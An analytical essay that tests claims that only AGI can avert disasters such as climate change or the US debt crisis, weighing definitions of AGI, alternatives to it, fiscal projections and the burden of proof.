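# Can only AGI solve the world's pressing problems? How to evaluate claims that AI is needed to avert a disaster

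## What does it mean to say that only AGI can solve a problem?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Some heads of AI companies, investors and philosophers believe that humanity will not overcome its largest problems without AGI or something close to it. They cite climate change, disease, public debt (Elon Musk's example) and attacks that use AI. A necessity claim says that people will not avert a given disaster, or solve a given problem, without a specified kind of AI. It is much stronger than the claim that AI would be useful, and it needs different evidence.

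Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, made roughly this kind of claim in an interview with TIME magazine (Perrigo, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*). Asked for the best case if somebody creates AGI, he said that AI might cure all diseases in ten or more years, and then turned to climate. He did not think people would solve it "in any other way, other than more technology", such as new types of energy developed with AI's help. He doubted that people would act collectively fast enough to make much difference. He said "I think we need the cavalry today", and that he would be very worried about society if something as transformative as AI were not on the way.

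Perrigo had asked about AGI, but Hassabis doesn't mention it in the sentence on climate. He calls technology indispensable, and includes AI-assisted technology as one part of it. A reader could agree with all of this and conclude only that the world needs cheaper batteries, however engineers develop them.

Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, made a similar claim, also about AI in general, at a US think tank in 2024. According to ITPro's *‘We're not going to hit the climate goals anyway’*, an interviewer asked him whether the world could meet AI's demand for energy and still keep pace with its climate goals. Schmidt replied that the world would miss the goals anyway, "because we're not organized to do it", and that he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it".

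### Which AI?

Narrow AI is built for one task or a small family of tasks. Hassabis won his share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for a narrow system, AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional structures of proteins. Self-driving cars are also narrow, so *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) leaves them out of its scope. A narrow system can still be highly skilled. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" scheme grades breadth and skill separately. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) reports that the scheme rates AlphaGo, which plays only the board game Go, as "Virtuoso", the level of the 99th percentile of skilled adults.

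A general-purpose model can handle many kinds of task, whether or not it is called AGI. The large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) described the abilities of such systems as "jagged" because the leading ones could answer expert-level questions in mathematics but struggled to count the objects in a picture.

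There is no agreed definition of AGI, as Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) found when they surveyed the definitions in use in *Unsocial Intelligence*. The level of ability required varies widely. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) sets it at roughly the intelligence of the median human. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult and test for it in ten areas, such as reasoning, memory and vision. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, reserves "full" AGI for a system that does essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of the top experts, and he points out that no single human can do that. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites press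 reports of an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft under which AGI is achieved when OpenAI's systems can generate at least $100 billion in profits.

Hassabis told Perrigo that he has always defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have. His test is whether it could have come up with general relativity from the information Einstein had. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) criticizes this definition for leaving out physical tasks. That criticism is fair, particularly for climate, because an AGI of Hassabis's kind could plan a power line but someone would still have to build it.

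Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *From AGI to ASI* explicitly excludes AlphaFold and AlphaGo because each outperforms all humans in only one domain.

What it means to say that only AGI can solve a problem depends on how AGI is defined. If the bar is lowest, at about median human intelligence, the claim looks odd, because the world already has several billion people at about that level and still has the problem. Such an AGI would add more workers, and faster and cheaper ones, so anyone who thinks it indispensable has to show that the problem persists for lack of labour. The claim makes more sense on its face at Aguirre's bar, since a system of that kind might find things that people would not, but nobody has one to test.

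### What AGI has to beat

To say that only AGI can solve a problem is to compare it with three alternatives. People might solve the problem without any AI, through existing technology, money and politics. They might also solve it with narrow AI, or with the general-purpose models they already have. The proper baseline is what would happen without the proposed AI if people seriously tried the best of these other methods, usually in combination.

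Hassabis's argument about climate addresses part of the first rival: he expects collective action to be too slow. He may be right, but that would leave open whether the technology he hopes for has to come from AGI. To show that better batteries, which are on his list, depend on AGI, one would have to show that well-funded chemists would fail to develop them, even with help from today's best language model or a program trained only on materials data. Aguirre writes that AI researchers used to justify their field with lists of new medicines and new materials. He asks whether AGI "rather than AI in general" is necessary for such goals, and thinks it is not.

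### Helpful, fast, enough, necessary

People who talk about AI and the world's problems tend to confuse four claims: that AI would help solve a problem, that it would solve it sooner, that it would be sufficient to solve it, and that it is necessary. In cooking, for example, a sharp knife helps a cook who would have made dinner anyway with a blunt one. A pressure cooker makes the same stew two hours sooner. A takeaway is sufficient for dinner, but you could have dinner without one. Heat is necessary to make a boiled egg, though you also need an egg.

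The claim that AI helps is modest and the easiest to support. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) opens with the claim that AGI has the potential to "help solve some of humanity's most pressing problems". Hassabis also starts there, describing climate and disease as problems that "will be helped by AI solutions". In the same answer, he talks of curing perhaps all diseases with AI, which is close to saying that AI is enough, and says that there is no way to deal with climate except through technology, which is a necessity claim. Agreeing that AI will help is no reason to accept that technology is the only way.

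People in less senior corporate roles make the same slide. ITPro quotes Lisa Wee, head of sustainability at AVEVA, an industrial software company, who says that "any chance of meeting sustainability targets" depends on deploying technology. She makes a weaker claim about AI, which is that it can help firms make sense of their data and find more sustainable ways of working.

AI could be necessary to solve a problem without being sufficient, and the reverse is also possible. For example, an AI might design a vaccine that no human team would ever have found, but doctors would still have to run the trials and factories would have to make the doses. Necessity is harder to judge when speed matters, because a faster method becomes necessary if every slower one would miss a deadline. Hassabis makes this kind of claim when he says that collective action won't come "quick enough". To assess it, we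 need the deadline and an estimate of how late the alternatives would be. He gives neither, which is excusable in an interview, but a policy argument should include both.

### If AGI is already here

Some people say AGI already exists, though the discussion so far has treated it as a future technology. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI began to roll out its model GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I think we're there". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, reports the remark and leaves the verdict to the reader. Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. OpenAI trained Astra on Nvidia's chips, and the AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to say so (Fortune, 2026). The writer Robin Sloan, who sells neither chips nor models,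 had already declared AGI here in January because "generality has been achieved" (Sloan, 2026, *AGI is here (and I feel fine)*).

Many people dispute Huang's claim that OpenAI's Astra marks the arrival of AGI. In Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026), Marcus complains that Huang offered "no evidence and no definitions" and says that Astra meets one or two of the ten items on a list he drew up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026) rightly notes that the list is a proposal, not an accepted standard. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that there are trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney rejects the announcement because, in her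 view, nobody has a definition of AGI stable enough to judge it by.

Test results don't settle whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is AGI. ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI systems on unfamiliar puzzle games, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% under the foundation's standard conditions and 99.9% with memory features that OpenAI designed for the model. With those features, Astra also needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize still says "we are not claiming that it is AGI", because its games, unlike the world, have fixed rules and closed goals. OpenAI's charter instead judges AGI by paid work, where the evidence for Astra is weaker. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra ranked well below its predecessor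 on one outside test of workplace tasks across 44 occupations.

*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, accuses the critics of moving the goalposts. Marcus co-wrote the well-educated-adult definition, as did Schmidt, but Forrester objects that Marcus now argues from a harder list, with several items that look more like superintelligence. The objection has some force against Marcus, but it doesn't show that Astra passes the easier test. The paper by Hendrycks and colleagues came out eleven months before Astra, and it gave GPT-5, OpenAI's model of August 2025, 57% overall and zero for storing new long-term memories.

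A further benchmark may not help much. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tested a generic claim that AGI has arrived against the main families of definition. The claim met only the definitions based on task performance. It did not meet those based on human psychological testing or speed of learning, and the economic definitions could not settle it without evidence that the systems replace labour. He did the scoring alone and used evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the results don't cover Astra in particular. They do explain how well-informed people can disagree about whether the same system is AGI.

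If Brockman is right, AGI already exists and has not solved climate change. Someone who claims that only AGI can solve it could reply that the new system, Astra, needs time. That is reasonable after a few weeks, but the more years pass, the more this reply implies that something else is limiting progress, such as construction or political agreement. They could also reply that Astra is too weak. The claim then becomes "only something stronger than today's AGI can solve this", which moves the requirement towards superintelligence. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has already shifted his vocabulary in that direction. Information Age reports that he calls AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" and says that people at OpenAI talk much more about a "continuous ramp of superintelligence".

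If Walsh and Marcus are right instead, the claim keeps its original target, but Astra is now one of the existing general-purpose models that AGI has to beat. Those models are considerably stronger than they were when Hassabis spoke in 2025. On either view, if someone responds to every disappointing model by pointing to the next one, no result could ever disprove their claim.

A claim that only AGI can solve a problem is easier to check if it names the ability required instead of using the label "AGI". In The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares working with current AI to having a brilliant recruit for whom it's "always their first day at the job", because the systems do not keep learning. Hassabis's relativity test concerns another missing ability, inventing deep new hypotheses. A critic can then ask whether making a cheaper battery requires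 such hypotheses, or whether a vaccine programme fails because its software does not keep learning.

### What the claim is for

People mainly use the claim to argue against slowing or limiting AI, and Schmidt does so most openly. His wording is weaker than a claim that AI is necessary, since someone can bet on one option without believing that all the others would fail. His argument depends on the premise that the world will miss its climate goals anyway. If every other route has already failed, limiting AI removes the last chance of success, and almost any downside of building it seems acceptable. But missing the goals by a little is better than missing them by a lot, and ITPro contrasts Schmidt's bet with a Morgan Stanley forecast that generative AI will roughly triple the data-centre industry's carbon emissions through 2030.

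Aguirre, by contrast, wants governments to cap the computing power used for AI and to "close the gates" to AGI and superintelligence, while companies keep building controllable tools. If the necessity claim is true, his plan gives up cures and a stable climate. If tools can solve these problems instead, the plan slows progress somewhat and avoids what he regards as a threat to civilisation. Much of the disagreement between the two positions therefore depends on whether AGI is necessary, and hardly any of it on whether AI is useful, which Aguirre accepts.

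People can believe that AGI is close, or already here, without agreeing with Schmidt. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that on the day Huang announced its arrival, OpenAI's own chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns. Hassabis doesn't draw Schmidt's conclusion either. In the interview with Perrigo, he asks for international standards on how companies build and deploy these systems, and says that the question of cooperation keeps him up at night. He needs countries to act together on AGI, which he put at perhaps five to ten years away, yet he doubts that they will do so in time on climate change, which they have known about for decades.

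## What would have to be true for AI to be necessary?

Anyone who says that only AGI can avert a disaster is making several claims at once, and can argue well for one of them while saying nothing about the rest. Five conditions have to hold before the claim gives people a good reason to build the AI:

1. The disaster is likely on the baseline, with the other methods seriously tried.
2. A missing capability stands in the way. Nobody knows how to do something, or nobody can do it well enough.
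3. No narrower method will supply that capability in time.
4. The proposed AI will arrive in time.
5. People can carry out its answer, and will.

If the first three conditions hold, the AI is necessary, but it might still never arrive, and then the disaster would happen. People who call AI necessary nearly always want somebody to build it or stop obstructing it, and justifying that also requires the last two conditions.

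Suppose a believer thinks each of the five conditions is 80% likely. The chance that all five hold is then 0.8^5, or about 33%. At 90% each it is 59%, and at 70% each it is 17%. The chance that the first three hold, at 80% each, is 51%, so even someone who thinks each of those conditions is likely should consider "AI is necessary" only slightly more likely than not.

That arithmetic treats the conditions as independent, and they aren't. If the five conditions always held or failed together, the probability that all of them hold would be 80%, the same as for any single condition. If no two ever failed together, the five 20% chances of failure would add up to 100%, so one condition would always fail. Giving each condition an 80% chance is therefore consistent with any probability from 0 to 80% that all five hold.

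Some of the dependence between the conditions makes it easier to argue that AI is necessary. Someone who has shown that the disaster is likely even when people try the best other methods has also shown most of what condition 3 requires. The deadline makes the argument harder. If the disaster is five years away, slower methods will probably be too late, but the AI may be too late as well. If it is fifty years away, there is time to develop both the AI and the alternatives.

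The usual method is to estimate the probability of each condition, assuming the earlier ones hold, and then multiply the probabilities. People do this badly, and splitting any claim into enough steps can make it look unlikely. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win. Silver supposed that Trump had to survive six stages with a 50% chance at each, but a candidate who gets through the early stages is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, so 50% was too low for the later ones. Listing the conditions is more useful for finding the weakest one than for producing a final probability. How high that probability should be before anyone acts depends partly on the risks of the AI itself.

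### No method, no time or no will

People who say that nothing else will work can mean three different things.

They may mean that nobody knows a method, as with predicting an earthquake a few days ahead. This is technical necessity, and it already meets condition 2. They still have to show that the missing idea will come from the kind of AI they name, and not from better sensors, a program trained only on seismic records or a researcher's chance discovery. That is hard to show when nobody knows what the method will require.

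People who say AI is necessary may mean that other methods exist but are too slow. Hassabis's doubts about collective action on climate are an example. Evaluating this claim requires knowing the deadline, how long the other methods would probably take, and realistically when the work would be finished with AI. Suppose a project takes ten years to design and fifteen to build. An AI that produces the design overnight saves only the ten years. If nothing else could speed up the work, the AI is necessary for deadlines between fifteen and twenty-five years away. People could meet a later deadline without the AI, and they would miss an earlier one even with it. Clinical trials can similarly set a minimum time for producing a medicine.

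Or they may mean that good methods exist but people will not use them. Schmidt makes a claim of political necessity when he says he expects the world to miss its climate goals because "we're not organized to do it". This doesn't explain why people would carry out an AI's plan when they reject the existing ones. Most rejected plans are clear enough, but people reject them because somebody has to pay more, receive less or live next to the power line, and a cleverer plan may still leave some people worse off.

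The best argument that AI could overcome political opposition is that it could make the solution so cheap that people would have little left to object to. That is quite plausible for some problems, but anyone who argues this has to show that nothing except AI would make the solution that cheap, which is a technical claim rather than a political one. Another argument is that AI might be better at finding compromises and arguing for them. But voters who ignore economists may also ignore software, and a system that could persuade reluctant voters to accept higher taxes could also persuade them to accept harmful policies. AI could also impose the solution without people's consent, as a coup would, but few people who call AI necessary say they mean this.

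### Necessity in self-defence

Moral philosophers have a more exact idea of necessity, which they developed for cases where someone harms an attacker in defense. On the standard account, a defensive act is necessary if no less harmful option has a comparable chance of success. Someone who can keep an intruder out by locking the door is therefore not allowed to shoot him. If the lock is broken, trying to lock the door is still less harmful, but it is much less likely to work, so it doesn't make shooting unnecessary.

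Seth Lazar (2012), in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, argues, roughly, that when defensive options differ in both harm and effectiveness, the extra harm of one must be justified by its extra reduction in risk, as a reasonable person would judge it on the defender's evidence. If a gun stops the attacker 95% of the time and pepper spray 90% of the time, the extra five percentage points hardly justify killing someone. But shooting may well be justified if the spray works only 30% of the time.

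This standard is easier to meet than the everyday meaning of "only", because the alternatives don't have to be hopeless, just clearly less likely to succeed. It is stricter in other ways, because AI's possible harms count against it and its own chance of success is part of the comparison. An investor who thinks a carbon tax has a 20% chance of passing also has to estimate the chance that the AI arrives, works and gets used.

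The standard also helps with claims of political necessity. An option counts only if the defender can take it, but refusing to take it doesn't remove it. If a man could have locked the door but chose not to, he can't plead that he had to shoot. Likewise, a legislature that could solve a problem by passing a law is making an excuse when it says only AI can solve it. An engineer who says the same thing may be making a fair judgement, because the legislature's refusal is outside the engineer's control and it can be sensible to plan around it.

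### Musk's claim about the national debt

Elon Musk's statements about the US national debt are a good case for the test because several groups of economists have published numbers on it. In 2025 he told the podcaster Nikhil Kamath that large-scale AI and robotics are "pretty much the only thing that's going to solve the U.S. debt crisis" (quoted in Pringle, 2026, *Elon Musk says AI is the only way to fix the $40 trillion ...*). Musk's claim was stronger by February 2026, when another podcaster, Dwarkesh Patel, asked him why he had bothered to cut spending at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) if AI was about to bring double-digit economic growth. Musk replied that he had hoped to delay bankruptcy long enough for AI and robots to "help solve" the debt, then immediately corrected himself, saying "it's the only thing that could solve the national debt". Without them, he said, the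 country is "1000% going to go bankrupt".

"Bankrupt" is probably the wrong word. A company goes bankrupt when it can't get the money to pay its creditors, but the US government owes dollars, which the United States can create. Fortune, reporting the interview, notes that borrowing in its own currency and the Federal Reserve's ability to buy bonds both reduce the risk of an outright default. Musk seems to agree, because a few minutes later he complained to Patel that states can go bankrupt but the federal government "just prints more money". The danger he describes there is closer to inflation.

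There is a real danger all the same. Economists measure it by debt relative to GDP, which is what the government owes as a share of what the country produces in a year. The ratio changes each year by roughly this amount:

primary deficit + (interest rate − growth rate) × debt ratio

The primary deficit is the deficit before interest payments, and growth means growth of GDP in dollars. *An Update on the Federal Budget Outlook* (Auerbach and Gale, 2026) gives the official projections for 2056: a primary deficit of 2.2% of GDP, an interest rate 0.63 points above the growth rate, and debt at 175% of GDP. In the formula, these figures add more than three points to the debt ratio every year, without limit. Interest would cost 6.9% of GDP, up from 3.3% in 2026, and would be the largest item in the budget.

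The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a group that campaigns for lower deficits, has warned of six kinds of fiscal crisis that could follow. Fortune quotes its view that "some form of crisis is almost inevitable" without a change of course, and that nobody can know when. So Musk is right that the path is dangerous, but nobody can say by what date AI would have to arrive.

The projections come from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes budget forecasts for Congress. These baseline projections show what happens if Congress leaves tax and spending laws generally unchanged. We can't use them to judge Condition 1, which is about what happens if people seriously try the alternatives.

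### What faster growth would do to the debt

AI would mainly help with the debt by raising total factor productivity (TFP), which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. The CBO expects TFP in most of the private economy to grow by 1.1% a year, including 0.1 points from AI over the coming decade. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) estimates how several rates of growth would affect the debt. In its first scenario, AI adds another 0.5 points a year for thirty years, everybody's income rises in proportion, and the economy ends up 16% larger. The CBO expects debt to rise from 101% to 175% of GDP, but in this scenario it reaches only 136%, so debt rises by about half as much. If the effect scales in proportion, holding debt at today's level would take nearly a full extra point of TFP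 growth every year for three decades.

Only 2 of the 39 points come from extra tax revenue. Another 7 come from the larger economy making the existing debt relatively smaller, after allowing for higher interest rates. The other 30 come from government spending that grows more slowly than the economy. Social Security payments to people who have already retired rise with prices, not wages, so retirees fall behind as workers get richer. In the calculation, discretionary spending, which includes defence, research and transport, also shrinks from 6.1% of GDP to 4.5%. Dynan and colleagues warn that the improvement may be "at least partly illusory", because Congress has kept much of this spending roughly level relative to GDP for decades. Even if AI supplied the growth, Congress would have to leave a good deal of it unspent to get the full 39 points.

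In their fourth scenario, AI adds a percentage point to annual growth and the economy ends up 35% larger. Unemployment rises by two percentage points, the share of people in the labour force falls by four, and all of the extra income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth of the population. Debt relative to GDP is 49 percentage points lower than the CBO projects. The reduction is the same in a milder scenario with half the growth and the usual split between wages and capital within the richest fifth. The United States taxes capital more lightly than labour. The economists put the tax rate on the new capital income at about 15%, a rough estimate that rests on several assumptions, compared with an average of 25.9% on the income of the top fifth. If workers in the top fifth also shared in the gains of the fourth scenario, debt would be 94 points lower than projected, and smaller relative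 to GDP than it is now. Since the extra growth is the same in both versions of that scenario, the 45-point difference comes from who gets the income and how the government taxes it.

*Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* (Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash, 2026) looks ten years ahead and finds that a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity could cut yearly deficits from roughly 6% of GDP to 2%. Pringle quotes the paper's comment on that result: "Here, the techno-optimists are validated". The paper then adds five effects that an AI boom in particular might have: people live longer and draw more benefits, displaced workers need support, income moves from wages to lightly taxed capital, interest rates rise, and an AI arms race pushes up defence spending. Together these could cancel more than half of the gain, and Pringle puts the worst case at two-thirds.

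If AI helps people live longer, it could add a meaningful amount to pension spending. Fortune (2026) reports an estimate that a highly disruptive scenario could add 3 million people of retirement age by 2036. Most of us would still call longer lives a success, because reducing the deficit isn't the only goal that matters.

After those effects, the deficit would be around 4 to 5% of GDP. Harris and colleagues conclude that AI is unlikely to resolve the imbalance by itself. That conclusion depends somewhat on whether the goal is to balance the budget or only to stop debt from growing faster than the economy. When debt is about equal to GDP, the ratio between them stays level if the total deficit, including interest, is the same percentage of GDP as GDP's annual growth in dollars. If GDP grew by 5% a year in dollars, a 5% deficit would therefore meet the second goal.

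The Budget Lab at Yale took its assumptions from a survey of economists and technologists. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* reports the results for 2035, assuming productivity grows by 2.5% a year for five years instead of the 1.8% of the past decade. Debt stays at about today's level if everyone who loses a job finds another. It rises if many people leave the labour force, and rises faster if the government supports them generously.

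| Projection | Assumption | Debt, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Dynan and colleagues, after 30 years | CBO projection | 175 |
| | +0.5 points of TFP growth, gains shared in proportion | 136 |
| | +1 point, all gains to capital owners in the top fifth | 126 |
| | +1 point, gains to capital and labour in the top fifth | 81 |
| Yale Budget Lab, 2035 (Axios) | No AI productivity surge | 118 |
| | Surge with full employment | 100.3 |
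| | Surge, displaced workers get about $5,500 a year each | 108 |
| | Surge, displaced workers get about $42,000 a year each | 112 |

Martha Gimbel, who runs the Budget Lab, told Fortune (2026) that AI is unlikely to be a "free, infinite money tree". A later analysis from her group seems to weaken Musk's case further. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) reports that rapid AI growth, with a falling share of income going to workers, would raise federal revenue by $216 billion in 2030, about a tenth of the $2.2 trillion deficit the CBO expects that year. The benefits of faster growth would keep building after 2030. According to an estimate in Reason (2026), one extra percentage point of productivity growth a year would bring in $143 billion in 2028 and $834 billion in 2036. Even the 2036 gain would cover only a fifth of that year's deficit, under a gloomier projection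 than the CBO's.

Not everyone accepts that growth would help at all. A columnist in the Washington Examiner ran a model in which higher productivity worsens the deficit by raising interest rates on a large debt and pushing up the price of health care. Dynan and colleagues also expect interest rates to rise, by about as much as productivity growth does, but they calculate that this offsets only part of the gain. If rates didn't rise, their first scenario would take off another 12 points.

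None of these economists models what Musk expects. At 10% growth a year, the economy would double in a little over seven years, and the existing debt would halve relative to GDP, which would beat every scenario in the table. Interest rates would probably rise too, reducing the gain as old bonds came due. Deflation is a larger problem. Musk himself told Kamath that AI and robots would probably cause significant deflation, because output would grow faster than the supply of money. The debt is a fixed number of dollars, so falling prices make it harder to repay. If output rose by 10% and prices fell by 10%, GDP in dollars would shrink slightly and the debt ratio would not improve. The Federal Reserve would presumably try to prevent this, and a government that "just prints more money" ought to be able to. Reducing the debt ratio would then depend on monetary policy as well as on robots.

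### Stabilising the debt without AI

Auerbach and Gale calculate that bringing debt back to 99% of GDP in 2056 by ordinary means would take permanent tax rises or spending cuts worth 2.33% of GDP, starting in 2027. In today's economy that is about $707 billion a year, equal to 14% of all federal tax revenue or 12% of spending other than interest. The amount needed grows if Congress waits, and is substantially larger if Congress extends its temporary tax cuts and maintains services. In that case, debt would reach 211% of GDP without the tax rises or spending cuts.

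Over a shorter period of ten years, the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *$10 Trillion to Get to 3% and Other Fiscal Goals* estimates that holding debt at 100% of GDP would cost $9.5 trillion. Reducing the deficit to 3% of GDP by 2036 would have a similar effect and cost about $10 trillion. In *The Case for a 3% of GDP Deficit Target*, the committee equates this to an 11% cut in spending before interest, or a 12% rise in revenue. Its estimate agrees with Auerbach and Gale's on the scale, but the two are not independent evidence because they start from the same CBO figures.

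The adjustment would be painful, but how to make it is understood, and the United States has managed similar ones before. Congress's Joint Economic Committee points out that deficits were below 3% of GDP as recently as 2015 and that the budget last balanced in 2001. In *FY2027 Views and Estimates*, it says that reforms to Medicare, international taxation and immigration could provide about 40% of the adjustment. It advises against abrupt spending cuts, which can depress the economy, and prefers to stabilise the debt over ten or twenty years.

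Musk's own figures also suggest that the debt could be stabilised another way. He told Patel that if the government were 90% efficient, which he thought generous, waste and fraud would come to $750 billion a year. That is more than the $707 billion that Auerbach and Gale say would stabilise the debt. If he is right, Congress could solve the problem without robots by eliminating waste and fraud. His figure is probably wrong, though, because he assumed a level of efficiency rather than counting bad payments. Patel answered a related claim by citing an inspector general's estimate of about $70 billion in Social Security fraud over seven years, or $10 billion a year. Whether or not Musk's figure is right, it doesn't support the idea that nothing else could work.

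### Is AI enough, and is it necessary?

AI is probably not enough by itself. It could be enough if it added about a percentage point to productivity growth every year for thirty years, if workers shared the gains or the government taxed capital more heavily, and if Congress didn't spend the extra revenue. Displaced workers would also have to find jobs or manage on very little help. Each of these conditions is possible, but they are less likely to all hold together.

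The growth may also not come. US productivity has picked up recently, but the evidence conflicts on whether AI is responsible. Luck argues in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* that slower growth in labour input can explain slightly more than the whole increase, which leaves none of it to attribute to technology. Pringle, however, cites a June study by the Centre for Economic Policy Research that attributes a 1.8% rise in labour productivity in 2026 to AI. Dynan and colleagues note that output per person has grown at a fairly stable rate for 150 years, even as one important technology after another arrived. AI may be different, but none of those earlier technologies doubled the usual growth rate, as some people expect AI to do.

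Musk's claim that AI is necessary fails at condition 2. Congress already knows how to raise taxes and cut spending, and economists can estimate roughly how much of either it would take, so no capability is missing. There is also enough time, since a tax can take effect next year, sooner than the robots could. The claim is even weaker if it is about AGI, which Musk didn't mention. The fiscal models take a rate of productivity growth as an input, so their results are the same whether that growth comes from AGI, narrow AI or better management. Ordinary computers have raised productivity growth before. Reason notes that the technology boom of the late 1990s kept it about one point above its long-run trend from 1995 to 2005.

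The remaining possibility is that AI is politically necessary, and Musk has some evidence for this. According to Auerbach and Gale, changes in the law since the CBO's previous projection will reduce revenue by $4.9 trillion over a decade, so Congress has recently been moving in the wrong direction. Axios describes the political will to cut spending or raise taxes as "nowhere to be found". Someone who has watched this for twenty years could reasonably conclude that Congress will not act until a crisis forces it to.

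But the AI route depends on the same Congress. In Dynan and colleagues' first scenario, most of the improvement depends on legislators letting spending shrink relative to the economy. The best version of their fourth scenario depends on income that the government taxes at more than the capital rate. If Congress is as hopeless as Musk believes, it will spend the windfall or give it away in tax cuts. A Congress disciplined enough to save the windfall may also be able to achieve part of the fiscal improvement without it.

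The best reply is that saving a windfall is easier than making cuts. When the economy grows quickly, retirees can keep everything they were promised while the debt shrinks relative to the economy, and nobody has to vote to take money from them. This is a good argument that AI would help, perhaps a great deal. Dynan and colleagues doubt that it shows much more than that. They note that median real income in the United States is more than 50% higher than it was half a century ago, yet the public is still reluctant to accept higher taxes or lower benefits.

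Patel asked Musk why he hadn't used his time in Washington to fight tariffs and permitting rules, which also hold back growth. "I'm not the president," Musk said. That is a fair answer from him, but the president and Congress would need a different one because they have the power to change those policies.

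## Who has to prove the claim, and how strong must the proof be?

In a criminal trial, the prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and the defendant doesn't have to prove anything. In most civil cases, the person suing only has to show that their account is more likely than not. A burden of proof sets who must give evidence and how strong it must be before other people should act on it. No court hears claims that only AGI can avert a disaster, so the people arguing have to settle both questions themselves. Who carries the burden matters most when evidence is thin, because that side loses if neither can prove its case.

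### Three ways to place the burden

Ordinarily, whoever makes a claim has the burden of proving it. Musk says that only AI could solve the national debt, so he should show it. Another rule puts the burden on whoever would expose other people to a risk. A company that wants to build a chemical plant beside a school, for example, should show that the plant is safe. People also often put the burden on whoever wants to change present policy, since everyone knows at least roughly how present policy works.

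These rules often place the burden of proof on the same person. Suppose a chemist wants to pour an untested compound into a town's lake and says that nothing else will save the fish. She is making the claim, creating the risk and asking for the change, so she has to provide the evidence under all three rules.

The rules for assigning the burden of proof don't settle who bears it in the case of AGI. Companies are already trying to build it, so a campaigner who wants to halt them is asking for a change. But nobody has ever lived alongside a superintelligence, so the campaigner can reply that building one is the change. The risk seems to put the burden on the companies, because strangers would suffer if AGI went wrong. Someone who thinks AGI is necessary will answer that a halt also endangers strangers, by leaving them exposed to the disaster AGI is meant to avert. The rule that whoever makes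 a claim must support it applies to both sides, since "only a halt can keep us safe" needs evidence as much as "only AGI can save us".

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* suggests asking what each person has to prove and to what standard, because whether someone has "reversed" the burden depends on what counts as the status quo. Musk needs evidence that nothing except AI would work. A company that builds AGI needs evidence that it can do so safely, and a campaigner for a ban needs evidence that a ban would be obeyed and would do more good than harm. Failing to prove one of these claims doesn't prove another. If Musk can't show that AI is necessary, AI might still be safe and well worth having.

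The choice of rule also affects what people find out. The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri, whose work the encyclopedia describes, points out that a firm has a reason to study its product if it must show that the product is safe. If everyone assumes the product is safe until somebody proves otherwise, the firm may prefer not to study it. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, likewise sees a benefit in making firms research the risks. The same probably applies to claims that AI is necessary. An AI company that can raise money by saying that only AGI will solve a problem has little reason to pay for a study of the alternatives.

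How strong the evidence should be depends on what the speaker wants others to do. A plausible story may be enough to justify a research grant, but not to justify putting everyone alive at risk or cancelling other work on the problem.

### What would be enough

Nobody can prove that nothing else will work, because the alternatives include methods nobody has thought of yet. If we demanded conclusive proof, we would reject every claim that something is necessary, including the true ones. A surgeon who says that only an operation will save a patient can't rule out an undiscovered drug, but the patient would be foolish to wait for one. The surgeon can still list the other treatments, say how often each one works, and send the patient for a second opinion from a doctor who won't earn anything from the operation.

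That standard is sensible for AI too. Someone who claims that only AGI can solve a problem should list the serious alternatives, including combinations of them, and estimate each one's chance of success, its cost and when it would be ready. They should do the same for AGI, going through each condition from its arrival to its use. People with no stake in the answer should then check the estimates. Such people are hard to find, because most AI experts work for AI companies or want to, and battery experts have their own funding to protect. A panel of people with opposing interests may be the best available substitute, if it publishes its figures.

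The debate over the US debt comes fairly close to this standard. Auerbach and Gale estimated the cost of the ordinary remedy, and several other groups estimated what AI might contribute, so anyone can compare the two. Hassabis and Schmidt gave neither estimate for climate change.

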